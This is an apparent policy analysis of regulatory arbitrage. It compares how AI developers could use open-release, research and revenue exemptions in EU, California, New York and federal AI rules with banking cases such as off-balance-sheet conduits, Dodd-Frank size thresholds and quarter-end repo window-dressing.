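The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, copies California's definition of deployment. The act exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. These exemptions depend on the kind of institution a developer is, so a company can't qualify by choosing a licence.

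Open developers may still have a lighter load in practice, without any relabelling. California requires a company's safety framework to describe how it protects "unreleased" weights, so this requirement no longer applies to a model once its weights are public. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, and an open developer may never learn what other people do with copies on their own machines.

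The revenue test could matter more. A developer that gives its models away may earn much less than it spends, and so stay below the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. In California, an independent laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and took in $200 million a year would owe a basic release report and incident reports, but no safety framework. New York originally defined large developers by what they spent on computing, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts, but the amendments replaced that test with California's revenue figure and removed a clause that had covered models distilled from a frontier model.

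The federal FRONTIER Act bill would cover this laboratory. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a "substantial modification". This term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and such a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model through a paid service for a year could not rely on its old report to publish the weights. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria.

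The bill treats publication as a reason to reassess a model, on the grounds that publication can make it more dangerous. This is close to the opposite of the EU's reasoning, in which openness is a reason to require less documentation for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

People who modify open models could face more obligations under the American state laws than under the EU's one-third rule, which excludes nearly all of them. The state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this wording makes a company that fine-tunes someone else's open frontier model, even briefly, a frontier developer itself, because the computing used to train the original model counts toward the company's total. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

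### Export control, where publication can be an exit

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but publishing technology or software can take it outside the rules entirely. American export regulations have long excluded "published" technology and software, which roughly means material the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Requiring a licence to send a file to another country makes little sense once anyone there can download it.

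The US Commerce Department applied this logic to AI in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open model, so one company could have exempted its competitors' closed models by publishing a more powerful one. The department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, but the general exclusion for published technology did not depend on the rule.

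China has proposed a narrower exemption. An October 2026 draft from its commerce ministry would control exports of 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a company could not avoid the controls merely by calling a new transfer open.

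Publishing a model takes it entirely outside the rule, but a developer that games the rule this way gives up exclusive control of the model. A company that wants to sell a secret model to one foreign customer gains nothing by giving it to everybody. Publication mainly attracts companies that earn their money elsewhere, for example from cloud services, or whose models are no longer ahead of their rivals'. Such companies might well have published anyway.

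### How open are "open" models?

Researchers call it open-washing when a company describes a model as open while withholding much of what the word implies. The best-known early survey, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse's *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), examined more than 45 text and image generators against 14 criteria, including training data access, documentation quality and licence terms. Many of the models that companies called open source were "open weight" at best. Developers were especially reluctant to disclose what data they had used for training and fine-tuning.

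With the EU AI Act in mind, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that openness comes in degrees and has several parts, so a law that relies on one feature, such as the licence, gives developers a reason to supply only that feature. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of this work at Radboud University in the Netherlands, still grades models on each criterion separately instead of sorting them into open and closed.

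*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers on what they disclosed about their data, computing, models and effects on users. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later edition used different indicators and added companies. Publishing weights did not guarantee a good score, as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released weights but disclosed little about how they built their models.

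These surveys are good evidence that companies stretch the word "open" when nobody checks it, but weaker evidence that they do so to game regulation. The 2024 survey came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, and companies had other reasons to call their models open, such as attracting programmers and good publicity.

The surveys also use a stricter standard than the law does. A model whose developer hides the training data scores badly with Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, but it can still qualify under Article 53(2), which requires public weights, architecture and usage information. The article does not require the data, which the Act covers through a separate public summary. Researchers could therefore consider a model open-washed even though it is lawfully exempt by the Commission's standard. Conversely, a model may be quite well documented but get no exemption because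 it has a user cap.

### The case for the exemption, and the problem of recall

The EU exemption mostly benefits developers with few lawyers. Without it, a Canadian university group that publishes a mid-sized model would need to appoint a representative in the EU and write documentation for companies it has never dealt with. If the group decided against releasing the model in the EU because of this work, European start-ups would lose a model they could run and adapt without depending on a large supplier, and researchers would lose one they could inspect. Open developers can also be subject to duties that lawmakers wrote with hosted services in mind. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called this requirement a barrier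 to open-source development. The legislature left it out of the later SB 53.

But the shutdown duty was awkward for open developers because they cannot control the copies other people hold, which is also the main danger in open release. A company that hosts a model can block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies of weights it has published, and anyone who holds a copy can train away the safeguards. The Commission can request that a provider recall a model from the market, but for an open model this would remove only the official download and leave existing copies in use.

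How much this counts against the exemption depends on the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. AI has advanced a lot since then, so that finding is weak evidence about the risks of today's strongest models. The EU exemption does not cover those models, though, and releasing the weights of a weak model adds little danger when dozens of similar models are already available.

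The difficult cases are models just below the compute threshold, which may prove more capable than their training compute suggested. The Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk, but the provider's extra duties begin only when it learns of the decision. That may be soon enough for a hosted model. The developer of an open model could evaluate it thoroughly the following week but could not use the results to fix copies already downloaded.

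## Bank data: assets moved off the balance sheet

By July 2007, the conduits that banks used to take assets out of the capital calculation had grown to about $1.3 trillion. Their sponsors, mostly banks, held little or no capital against those assets. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examines who set up the conduits and what the sponsors promised investors, and finds that when the assets lost value, the sponsor paid in nearly every case.

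### How a conduit worked

The bank that set up a conduit was its sponsor. The conduit itself had no employees and no offices, as Arteta, Carey and colleagues explain in *Revenge of the Steamroller*, a Federal Reserve study. Law firms and investment managers did all its work, and the manager was usually the sponsor. A typical conduit operated like this:

1. It bought assets such as mortgages, customers' unpaid invoices or bonds backed by pools of loans. Many of these would take three to five years to pay off.
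2. It raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which want very safe investments.
3. When the paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper and used the proceeds to repay the old.
4. If investors refused to buy new paper, the sponsor had promised to step in and repay them in full.

The sponsoring bank earned a fee or kept the conduit's profits. Its promise in the last step made the paper safe enough for money market funds, and the bank's capital requirement depended on how it worded that promise.

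A credit guarantee obliged the bank to repay investors whatever had happened to the assets, while a liquidity guarantee applied only if the assets were not in default. On paper, a liquidity guarantee therefore covered a temporary shortage of cash and left investors to bear the losses on bad loans.

The difference mostly disappeared in practice, because banks defined default by measures that were slow to change. A pool of loans might count as in default only once the share of late payers passed a set level, and a bond only once a rating agency had downgraded it below investment grade. The paper matured much sooner, at a median of 28 days. Suppose a pool of mortgages started to go bad in March and reached the default level in September. Investors who heard the news in March could wait a few weeks for their paper to fall due and collect the full amount from the bank. By September the bank would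 own the mortgages and bear the loss.

Chen (2022), in *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage*, shows the same thing in a mathematical model. When maturities are shorter, each buyback costs the bank less, because paper about to fall due trades close to its full value, but the bank has to buy paper back more often, and this second effect is larger. As the average maturity approaches zero, the cost of a liquidity guarantee rises until it equals the cost of a credit guarantee on the same assets. Maturities also shorten in a panic, when investors will accept only overnight paper, so the two guarantees are most alike when the bank is most likely to have to pay.

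### What the label saved

To set capital for a promise, American regulators used a credit conversion factor, which is the percentage of the promise that counts as though the bank had already lent the money:

required capital = amount guaranteed × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%

For $100 million of assets with a risk weight of 100%, the results were as follows.

| Arrangement | Conversion factor | Required capital |
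|---|---|---|
| Bank holds the assets itself | Not needed | $8 million |
| Conduit holds them, with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8 million |
| Conduit holds them, with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $4 million |
| Conduit holds them, with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before 30 September 2004 | 0% | Nothing |
| The same guarantee from 30 September 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |

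The factors for liquidity guarantees come from *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), the final rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued jointly with three other American bank regulators. The one-year line was a notch, because before the 2004 rule a bank that wrote its guarantee for 364 days and renewed it each year would have needed no capital, while a guarantee two days longer would have required $4 million. The 0% factor had applied to short-term commitments in general, and the text in the Federal Register (2004) kept it for those that weren't liquidity guarantees. Chen dates the exemption to an accounting standard of 2000, but that standard governed whether a bank could treat assets as sold to a conduit, while capital regulation set the conversion factor.

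The saving in dollars was smaller for safer assets. Highly rated securities had a risk weight of 20%, so a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of them on its balance sheet, and $160,000 to back them with a short-term guarantee after 2004. Many sponsors also promised to absorb a first slice of losses. For $100 million of assets with a risk weight of 100% and a first slice of $10 million, the 2004 rule required $0.8 million for the slice and $0.72 million for the liquidity guarantee on the other $90 million. The total of $1.52 million was still about 80% less than the capital required to hold the assets directly.

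According to the OCC text, the regulators believed that a liquidity guarantee carried credit risk whatever its length, though less if it was short. They first proposed a factor of 20%. Seven of the organisations that commented called this too high, and six of those suggested 5% to 10%. One warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The regulators settled on 10%, which they thought was closer to the capital that banks themselves set aside for the risk.

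The same rule also gave banks a more valuable exemption. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in vehicles similar to conduits, and after its collapse the body that sets American accounting standards required many banks to bring conduit assets back onto their balance sheets. This would have raised the charge in the example back to $8 million, but the regulators excluded these assets from the capital calculation. The exclusion was temporary at first, and the Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced that July that it would be permanent. The regulators reasoned that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure" to their conduits.

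After 2004, the banks were relying on a treatment of conduits that regulators had debated and approved, though economists often call the rules a loophole. The regulators misjudged how much risk the banks were keeping.

American banks also had to pass a simpler test, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. The 2004 rule did not exempt conduit assets on the balance sheet from this test. Most large banks moved the assets off their balance sheets by selling "expected loss notes", whose buyers agreed to bear a conduit's losses in an average year. Defaults on highly rated assets had been rare, so this expected loss was tiny. One industry estimate put the notes at 0.1% of conduit assets, which meant a bank could sell a note of about $100,000 to keep $100 million of assets off its balance sheet, while still bearing the losses of a bad year. Acharya and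 colleagues report that Citibank restructured two large conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way, which left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

### Did banks set up conduits to save capital?

Acharya and colleagues collected reports by the rating agency Moody's on all 938 conduits it rated between 2001 and 2009. Market participants confirmed that these were effectively the whole market. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules of any financial firms, sponsored 74% of it. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's $91 billion of Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind.

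The banks' choice of guarantee suggests that they wanted to save capital. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of all paper and credit guarantees only 13%, although credit guarantees would have reassured investors at least as well. Credit guarantees saved no capital, and sponsors outside the bank capital rules used them more often. The remaining paper had weaker protection. Some conduits could delay repayment, usually for up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before investors were repaid. Others, called structured investment vehicles, also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee.

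Acharya and colleagues then tested whether banks that were short of capital used conduits more. They followed 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets from 2000 to 2006. When a bank's ratio of equity to total assets rose by one standard deviation, its liquidity-guaranteed paper fell by an amount equal to 10.4% of its equity. This is a large difference, since the average bank had paper worth about 25% of its equity. The link with the official Tier 1 ratio was much weaker and not statistically significant. Acharya and colleagues had expected this weaker link because moving assets into a conduit improves a bank's official ratio, so the bank no longer looks short of capital.

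This test is weaker because both of its measures depend on equity. The researchers measured a bank's conduit use relative to its equity, which is also the numerator of the capital ratio they compared it with. A bank that lost equity for an unrelated reason would therefore score higher on conduit use and lower on capital, even if its conduits had not changed. The researchers ran the same test on credit guarantees, which saved no capital, and found no significant link. That result eases this concern, but credit guarantees averaged only 1.8% of equity in the sample, so a real link would have been hard to detect.

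The timing also fits. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started again in late 2004, after the regulators had made the exclusion permanent. Liquidity-guaranteed paper from commercial banks rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, while paper from other sponsors showed no such increase. But these were also the years of the housing and credit boom. The charge for a short-term guarantee had gone up in 2004, from nothing to $0.8 million in the example, so if the rules explain the growth, it is probably because banks no longer feared the full $8 million charge.

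Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. The rule may not be the only reason. Arteta and colleagues list the large banks that sponsored one class of conduit in 2007, and none of the 18 large banks in Greece, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland is on the list, although those countries had no such rule.

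The most direct argument about motive is a rough profit calculation. If shareholders expect a return 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, holding capital equal to 8% of assets costs a bank 0.4% of those assets a year, or $400,000 on $100 million. Deutsche Bank and Mellon reported conduit revenue of about 0.1%, or $100,000 on the same amount. Acharya and colleagues conclude that a conduit would have lost money if its sponsor had been required to hold full capital against its assets. This holds for assets with a risk weight of 100%. With the 20% weight that American rules gave to top-rated securities, the capital would have cost about $80,000, and the conduit could have made a small profit before expenses.

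Banks were not assigned their capital rules at random, so each of these comparisons could have another explanation. Acharya and colleagues call their results "highly suggestive of regulatory arbitrage", which seems about right. The preference for liquidity guarantees is the hardest result to explain any other way. The data don't show how much smaller the market would have been if every guarantee had carried the full capital charge.

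### Who bore the losses

The evidence that banks kept the risk is stronger than the evidence about why, because it rests on who was repaid. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate on overnight conduit paper and the Federal Reserve's main rate rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. Many investors refused to renew their paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

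Acharya and colleagues tracked the paper that investors held when the run began. By the end of 2008, no conduit with a liquidity or credit guarantee had defaulted on its paper. The default rate was 7.4% for paper whose repayment the conduit could delay and 16.6% for structured investment vehicles. Overall, investors were repaid in full on 97.5% of the paper. Investors with liquidity guarantees did as well as those with credit guarantees. They would have shared the losses on bad assets if liquidity guarantees had worked as their name suggested.

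The banks' losses are much less certain. Conduits did not publish their losses, so Acharya and colleagues assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. At those rates, sponsors would have lost $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors at most about $5 billion. Share prices provide a rough check. Over the three days around 9 August, the share price of a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no conduits. No such gap appeared in any of the previous seven months.

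If the 30 largest bank sponsors had held 8% capital against their conduits, they would have needed about $69 billion more, or 6% of their existing capital. Some banks were far more exposed than this average suggests. Sachsen Landesbank, a government-controlled German bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August, eight days after the run began. Full capital requirements would not have covered every loss of this kind. Acharya and colleagues think the requirements would mainly have stopped banks from setting up most conduits.

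### Other motives, and the case that the harm was limited

Arteta and colleagues doubt that capital rules explain the riskiest conduits. They studied vehicles that bought highly rated securities in the market and funded them mostly with short-term debt. Of 148 large American and European banks, 35 sponsored at least one of these vehicles. They accounted for less than a third of all conduit paper but took on more risk than the most common kind of conduit, which financed customers' invoices and other short-term debts.

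From 2004, American sponsors had to hold some capital against their guarantees, while European sponsors held none. If capital rules were the main motive, European banks should have been more likely to sponsor these vehicles than similar American banks. Arteta and colleagues found no sign of this, but their estimate had a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points either way, so it doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. They also point out that European vehicles kept growing even though new international rules were about to impose a charge on them.

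Other characteristics predicted sponsorship better. Germany's Landesbanken, which are government-controlled regional banks, were about 24 percentage points more likely to sponsor a vehicle than otherwise similar banks. Banks with better executive pay practices were less likely to sponsor one, which suggests that some managers took risks their shareholders would not have wanted. Arteta and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Acharya and colleagues. They think banks moved some ordinary lending into conduits to escape capital requirements but set up the riskier vehicles mainly for other reasons. The profit calculation supports this, since the capital saving was smallest on highly rated securities.

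*Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Calomiris and Mason, 2003) argues that avoiding a capital rule can be harmless. Calomiris and Mason studied banks that sold credit card debts to investors and then supported those debts when they went bad, even though the banks had no legal duty to do so. They agree that this let banks avoid minimum capital requirements. But the banks still set their capital according to how risky the market thought they were, including the risk from the debts they had sold, and did not seem to be trying to exploit government protection. Calomiris and Mason favour an explanation they call efficient contracting. A bank knows more about its borrowers than investors do, so keeping some of the risk gives investors a reason to trust the loans it sells.

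That explanation could also account for part of a conduit guarantee. It fits poorly with a guarantee that covers nearly everything, because a bank with good loans should be able to reassure investors by keeping only a share of the risk. Calomiris and Mason were writing about credit cards before the crisis, so their conclusion that policymakers were overstating the problem does not carry over easily to the conduits of 2007.

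David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, made a more general case for tolerating regulatory arbitrage in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), describing it as a safety valve. The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of a corporate loan, whether the company was very safe or weak. If banks could not avoid this requirement on safe loans, they might stop making them or charge borrowers far more than the risk justified. Jones did not think arbitrage was harmless, because it also lets a bank's capital fall behind the risks it takes. Still, heavy use of an exemption can mean that the requirement it lifts is badly designed.

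Chen's study of 100 listed American banking groups from 2001 to 2009 offers evidence that investors can partly make up for a weak rule. About 18% of the groups had given liquidity guarantees. At average levels of late mortgage payments, the market value of these banks fell by 0.6% to 0.8% when the share of paper maturing overnight rose by one standard deviation. Credit guarantees had no such effect, as the model predicts. The banks with liquidity guarantees also kept their Tier 1 ratios 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher than comparable banks did. Investors apparently noticed the hidden risk, and the banks held more capital in response.

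Chen compared banks that looked similar on paper, but those that chose liquidity guarantees may have differed in ways the data don't capture. Conduits kept growing until the run began, despite investors' attention, and investors could do little about Sachsen Landesbank, which the government controlled. Regulators did not abolish the American exemption until 2010.

### Loans the bank never owned

In most accounts of conduits, a bank moves an asset it already holds off its balance sheet. Jones described a further step, "remote origination", in which a separate vehicle makes the loan itself. The bank finds the borrower, arranges the terms and promises to cover the first losses, but the loan is never on its books.

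This mattered because American rules at the time treated the same promise differently depending on who had owned the loans. Suppose a bank made $100 million of loans, sold them to a vehicle and promised to cover the first $10 million of losses. It needed capital equal to 8% of the full $100 million, or $8 million, as if it had never sold the loans. If the vehicle had made the loans itself and the bank gave the same promise, the bank needed only 8% of the $10 million it guaranteed, or $0.8 million. The borrowers and the bank's possible losses were the same in both cases. Regulators removed most of this difference in 2001.

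Remote origination is the closest banking parallel to relabelling AI development. A developer that has already trained a frontier model will find it hard to claim that somebody else did, but it could have a separate research institute train the next one with the developer's money, computers and seconded staff, then license the model from the institute. The developer could truthfully say that it had not trained the model. The European Commission's guideline on development done on another company's behalf would apply only if a regulator could show that the institute was acting for the developer rather than for itself.

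### The pattern to check for in AI rules

Neither an exempt label nor a separate company is suspicious in itself. Some banks sold loans outright, and the buyers then made the decisions and bore the losses. But with conduits, the sponsor kept control and risk even though the label changed.

| Feature | In a conduit | What to check at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt label | The bank called its promise short-term liquidity support | Does calling the work research, evaluation or open release remove a safety duty? |
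| Retained control | The sponsor usually managed a company with no staff | Who pays for the computing, holds the weights and decides how people use the model? |
| Retained risk | The bank repaid investors and took the losses | Can the model still do the harm that the duty was meant to prevent? |

Risk needs a different test in AI because many of the harms that frontier AI rules address would fall on the public, whereas a conduit's losses fell mostly on its sponsor. Handing a model to an institute that accepted full legal liability would not reduce the danger to outsiders if the model's capabilities, users and safeguards stayed the same. Shareholders also have less reason to worry about harm to strangers than about losses on a guarantee, so the market pressure that Chen found at banks would probably be weaker for AI developers.

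Regulators may not have the information they would need to check for control. Economists could study conduits because Moody's had recorded who sponsored each one and what the sponsor had promised. To check a research institute, regulators would similarly need its funding agreements, its computing contracts and a record of who uses its models and for what.

The pattern fits research exemptions better than open release, because a developer that publishes weights gives up control of them, which no conduit sponsor did with its assets. It fits open release more closely when the developer keeps a stronger premium version and most of the customers for itself.

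## Bank data: size thresholds, reporting dates and self-measured risk

A bank that used a conduit kept an asset's risk while taking the asset out of its capital calculation. Banks have responded to other rules in other ways, and some of those responses did reduce risk. When a figure that regulators watch goes down, one of three things may have happened:

- **The activity shrank.** The bank lends or borrows less, and the danger that the rule addressed has fallen too, at least at that bank.
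- **The activity moved.** Another branch, company or country now has the loans. The danger depends on how much capital and supervision there is in the new place, and on whether the bank would still bear the losses.
- **The bank reported the activity differently.** On most days it has the same loans and debts as before, but the official figure is lower. The danger is unchanged, and regulators now underestimate it.

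The official figure can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, economists have compared banks that faced a rule with similar banks that did not, or looked for the missing assets elsewhere.

### Staying below a size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gave American banks extra duties according to their total assets. At around $10 billion, a bank became subject to supervision by the federal consumer protection agency and a cap on its debit card fees. At $50 billion, the Federal Reserve supervised it more closely. This included stress tests, tighter capital and liquidity requirements, and a yearly plan for winding the bank up if it failed, according to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016).

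Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, first used an event study, which measures how markets react to news, to check whether these duties were worth avoiding. They inferred that banks above the thresholds faced higher net costs from the law. They then found that banks just below a threshold expanded their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest. One would expect this from a bank near a threshold, since it would save its remaining room to grow for its most profitable loans.

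Many banks eventually cross the $10 billion threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks grew more slowly as they approached it, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. A likely reason is that the new duties cost about the same at $11 billion as at $15 billion, so a bank that has to bear them is better off well above the threshold.

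For the higher thresholds of $50 billion and $250 billion, Liberty Street Economics had only anecdotes about banks staying just below the line. In 2019, regulators replaced the single category above $50 billion with four categories that add requirements in smaller steps. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) covers 2016 to 2023 and finds that the new framework reduced bunching just below the threshold. The size of the effect is uncertain because few American banks are this large and the pandemic increased deposits, but one would expect less bunching when smaller steps replace one large step.

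A bank can't easily get below a size threshold by relabelling its assets, because it has to hold fewer of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* uses this point to support asset thresholds, which it describes as objective, transparent and hard to arbitrage, though it also warns of "cliff" effects when so much depends on one number. Even if one bank shrinks, total lending in the economy may not, since a company that one bank turns away can borrow from another.

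Inflation also pushes banks over fixed thresholds even if they do no more business than before. In December 2026 the Federal Reserve was considering indexing its dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The equivalent in AI law is the threshold for training computation. Staying below it reduces the danger only if the developer accepts a weaker model.

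### Moving assets between legal entities

Foreign banks in the United States could also choose which part of the group held an asset. They operate there through both subsidiaries, which are separate companies, and branches, which are legally part of the foreign parent. American capital requirements for holding companies cover the subsidiaries but not the branches.

Deutsche Bank's American holding company, Taunus, had $355 billion of assets at the end of 2011. It gave up its status as a bank holding company early in 2012, when Dodd-Frank was tightening the capital rules for such companies. The Federal Reserve later made this kind of change less useful by requiring any foreign bank with at least $50 billion in its American subsidiaries to put all of them under a single "intermediate holding company" by July 2016. That company had to meet American capital requirements.

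In *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements, Kreicher and McCauley examined what happened next. The bank hosts the committee that writes the Basel rules. Five foreign banks with large bond-dealing businesses had to set up new holding companies. The control group was foreign banks that already had holding companies with their own capital. The rule changed little for them because they only needed to convert those companies.

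| Measure | Banks with new holding companies | Banks with existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of the US holding companies, third quarter of 2016 to third quarter of 2017 | Fell by about $100 billion, or 10% | Unchanged at $1.3 trillion |
| Assets of their US branches, end of 2015 to September 2017 | Rose 16% | Rose 6% |
| International (mostly offshore) claims as a share of all claims on US residents, 2014 to third quarter of 2017, by banks' home country | Rose from 24% to 33% | Rose from 43% to 45% |

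If the branches in the first group had grown only as fast as those in the second, they would have had $58 billion less in assets. The data support the claim that some assets moved and some may have gone, but they do not show how much of each. Subtracting the $58 billion from the $100 billion does not reliably measure how much activity disappeared, because the branch figures start nine months earlier and the international figures cover all of a country's banks, including those that the rule did not affect.

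To reduce their trading assets by $50 billion, the holding companies chose to move or cut US Treasury securities and kept their holdings of corporate bonds and the bonds of government-backed housing agencies roughly unchanged. By 2017, these banks had not stopped trading corporate bonds, which critics of the new capital rules had worried dealers would do.

Some banks acted before the deadline. In 2014 the Federal Reserve listed 17 banks that might need a new holding company, and five of them ended up below the threshold. But Royal Bank of Scotland had promised its main owner, the British government, that it would shrink anyway, and Mizuho still expected to set up a holding company later. The clearest case is Société Générale, whose subsidiaries held more than $50 billion in June 2015 and less than that by the end of the year. Deutsche Bank's new holding company reported $203 billion of assets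 in 2016, $152 billion less than Taunus had held, though a bank's assets can change for many reasons over nearly five years.

Kreicher and McCauley point out a weakness in their comparison. The control group did more ordinary banking and less trading, and faced lower capital surcharges for global size and complexity. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from pressures unrelated to the American rule.

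When a bank moves an asset to a branch, its home country still counts the asset in the capital requirement for the whole group. But the bank escapes the requirement to keep capital in the United States, where American creditors could reach it in a crisis. An AI developer could similarly assign its training or internal deployment to an affiliate that a law does not cover, unless the law treats the corporate group as one developer.

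### Lending through funds that banks finance

Some lending has moved from banks to private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies. Many of these funds also borrow from banks, and banks promise them credit lines that many funds may draw on at once in a crisis. Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman argue in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (2024) that banks and non-bank financial institutions (NBFIs) have become so interwoven, partly in response to bank regulation, that banks still bear credit and funding risks that seem to have left them. They therefore consider it misleading to say that lending has migrated from banks to NBFIs.

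In an invented example, a bank lends $100 million directly to companies. At a 100% risk weight and an 8% capital requirement, it needs $8 million of capital. Suppose it instead lends $60 million to a fund, which adds $40 million from its investors and makes the same company loans. If the bank's loan to the fund qualifies for a 20% risk weight, the bank needs $60 million × 20% × 8% = $0.96 million of capital.

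Unlike a conduit's sponsor, this bank has given up a good deal of risk, because the companies would have to default on more than $40 million before it lost anything on its loan. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein make the case for such funds in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025). They found that business development companies, American funds that lend to medium-sized firms, were very well capitalised by the standards that apply to banks. The lending moved partly because of capital rules, but it moved to lenders with more capital to absorb losses. Most of the remaining danger is in the credit lines and in funds that borrow more heavily.

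A large technology company could supply money and computing power to a smaller AI developer whose revenue is below California's $500 million threshold. The effect on public safety would depend on how carefully the smaller developer tested its models.

### Borrowing that disappears for a few days

If a regulator measures a bank only on certain dates, the bank has a reason to look different on those dates. Bankers call this window-dressing, and the best evidence of it comes from the market for repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank's trading arm sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The repo is in effect a short loan with the security as collateral, and it adds to the bank's assets and debts.

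Suppose a bank has $50 billion of capital and $1,250 billion of assets, a capital ratio of 4%. If it lets $100 billion of repos expire on the last day of the quarter and sells the securities, the ratio rises to 4.3%. It can borrow again and buy the securities back two days later.

*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) uses confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 of the American "tri-party" repo market, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. Before the end of each quarter, the trading arms of non-American banks cut their borrowing by an average of $170 billion, about a tenth of the whole market, and borrowed again soon afterwards. For comparison, the market shrank by $76 billion during the turmoil of 2008.

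American banks showed no such pattern. Munyan's explanation is that they had to report their average position over the quarter as well as the position on the last day, so a brief cut would barely have changed their figures. The non-American banks reported only the last day. Other differences between the countries' rules may have contributed, as Munyan accepts, but two further results support the explanation:

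- Banks with higher leverage, meaning less capital for each dollar of assets, made larger cuts at the end of the following quarter.
- The cuts remained when Munyan compared different borrowers from the same lender. If lenders had simply run short of cash at the end of the quarter, they would have had no obvious reason to turn away the non-American banks in particular.

The difference in reporting continued under the later Basel III rules. *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships* concludes that countries' uneven adoption of those rules gave foreign dealers a stronger reason to window-dress, while American dealers still reported leverage from daily figures.

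The banks in Munyan's study reported their debts accurately. They owed less on the reporting date, and Munyan found no sign that they had committed to buying the securities back. But they depended on overnight loans for nearly all of the roughly 62 trading days in an average quarter. Lenders can withdraw such loans at a day's notice, so the banks remained exposed to a run, and their published figures understated that risk. The banks also sold large amounts of agency bonds in the last days of each quarter and bought them back days later, which disturbed prices. When the banks cut their borrowing, money market funds, which lend much of the cash, were left with about $20 billion they could not invest.

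The same problem affects the capital surcharge for global systemically important banks, the large banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee scores each bank on its size, complexity and links to other banks, and a higher score can raise its capital requirement. The scores have relied heavily on year-end figures. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that banks made sizeable adjustments around year-end, particularly in derivatives, and that the committee's researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions to window-dressing.

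The committee explains in its consultation paper, published by the BIS, that scores are relative, so one bank's window-dressing raises the scores of banks that do nothing. If five identical banks each have $100 billion of derivatives, each has a 20% share. If one cuts its total to $60 billion for the last week of December, its share falls to 13% and each of the others rises to almost 22%, so an honest bank could face a higher surcharge.

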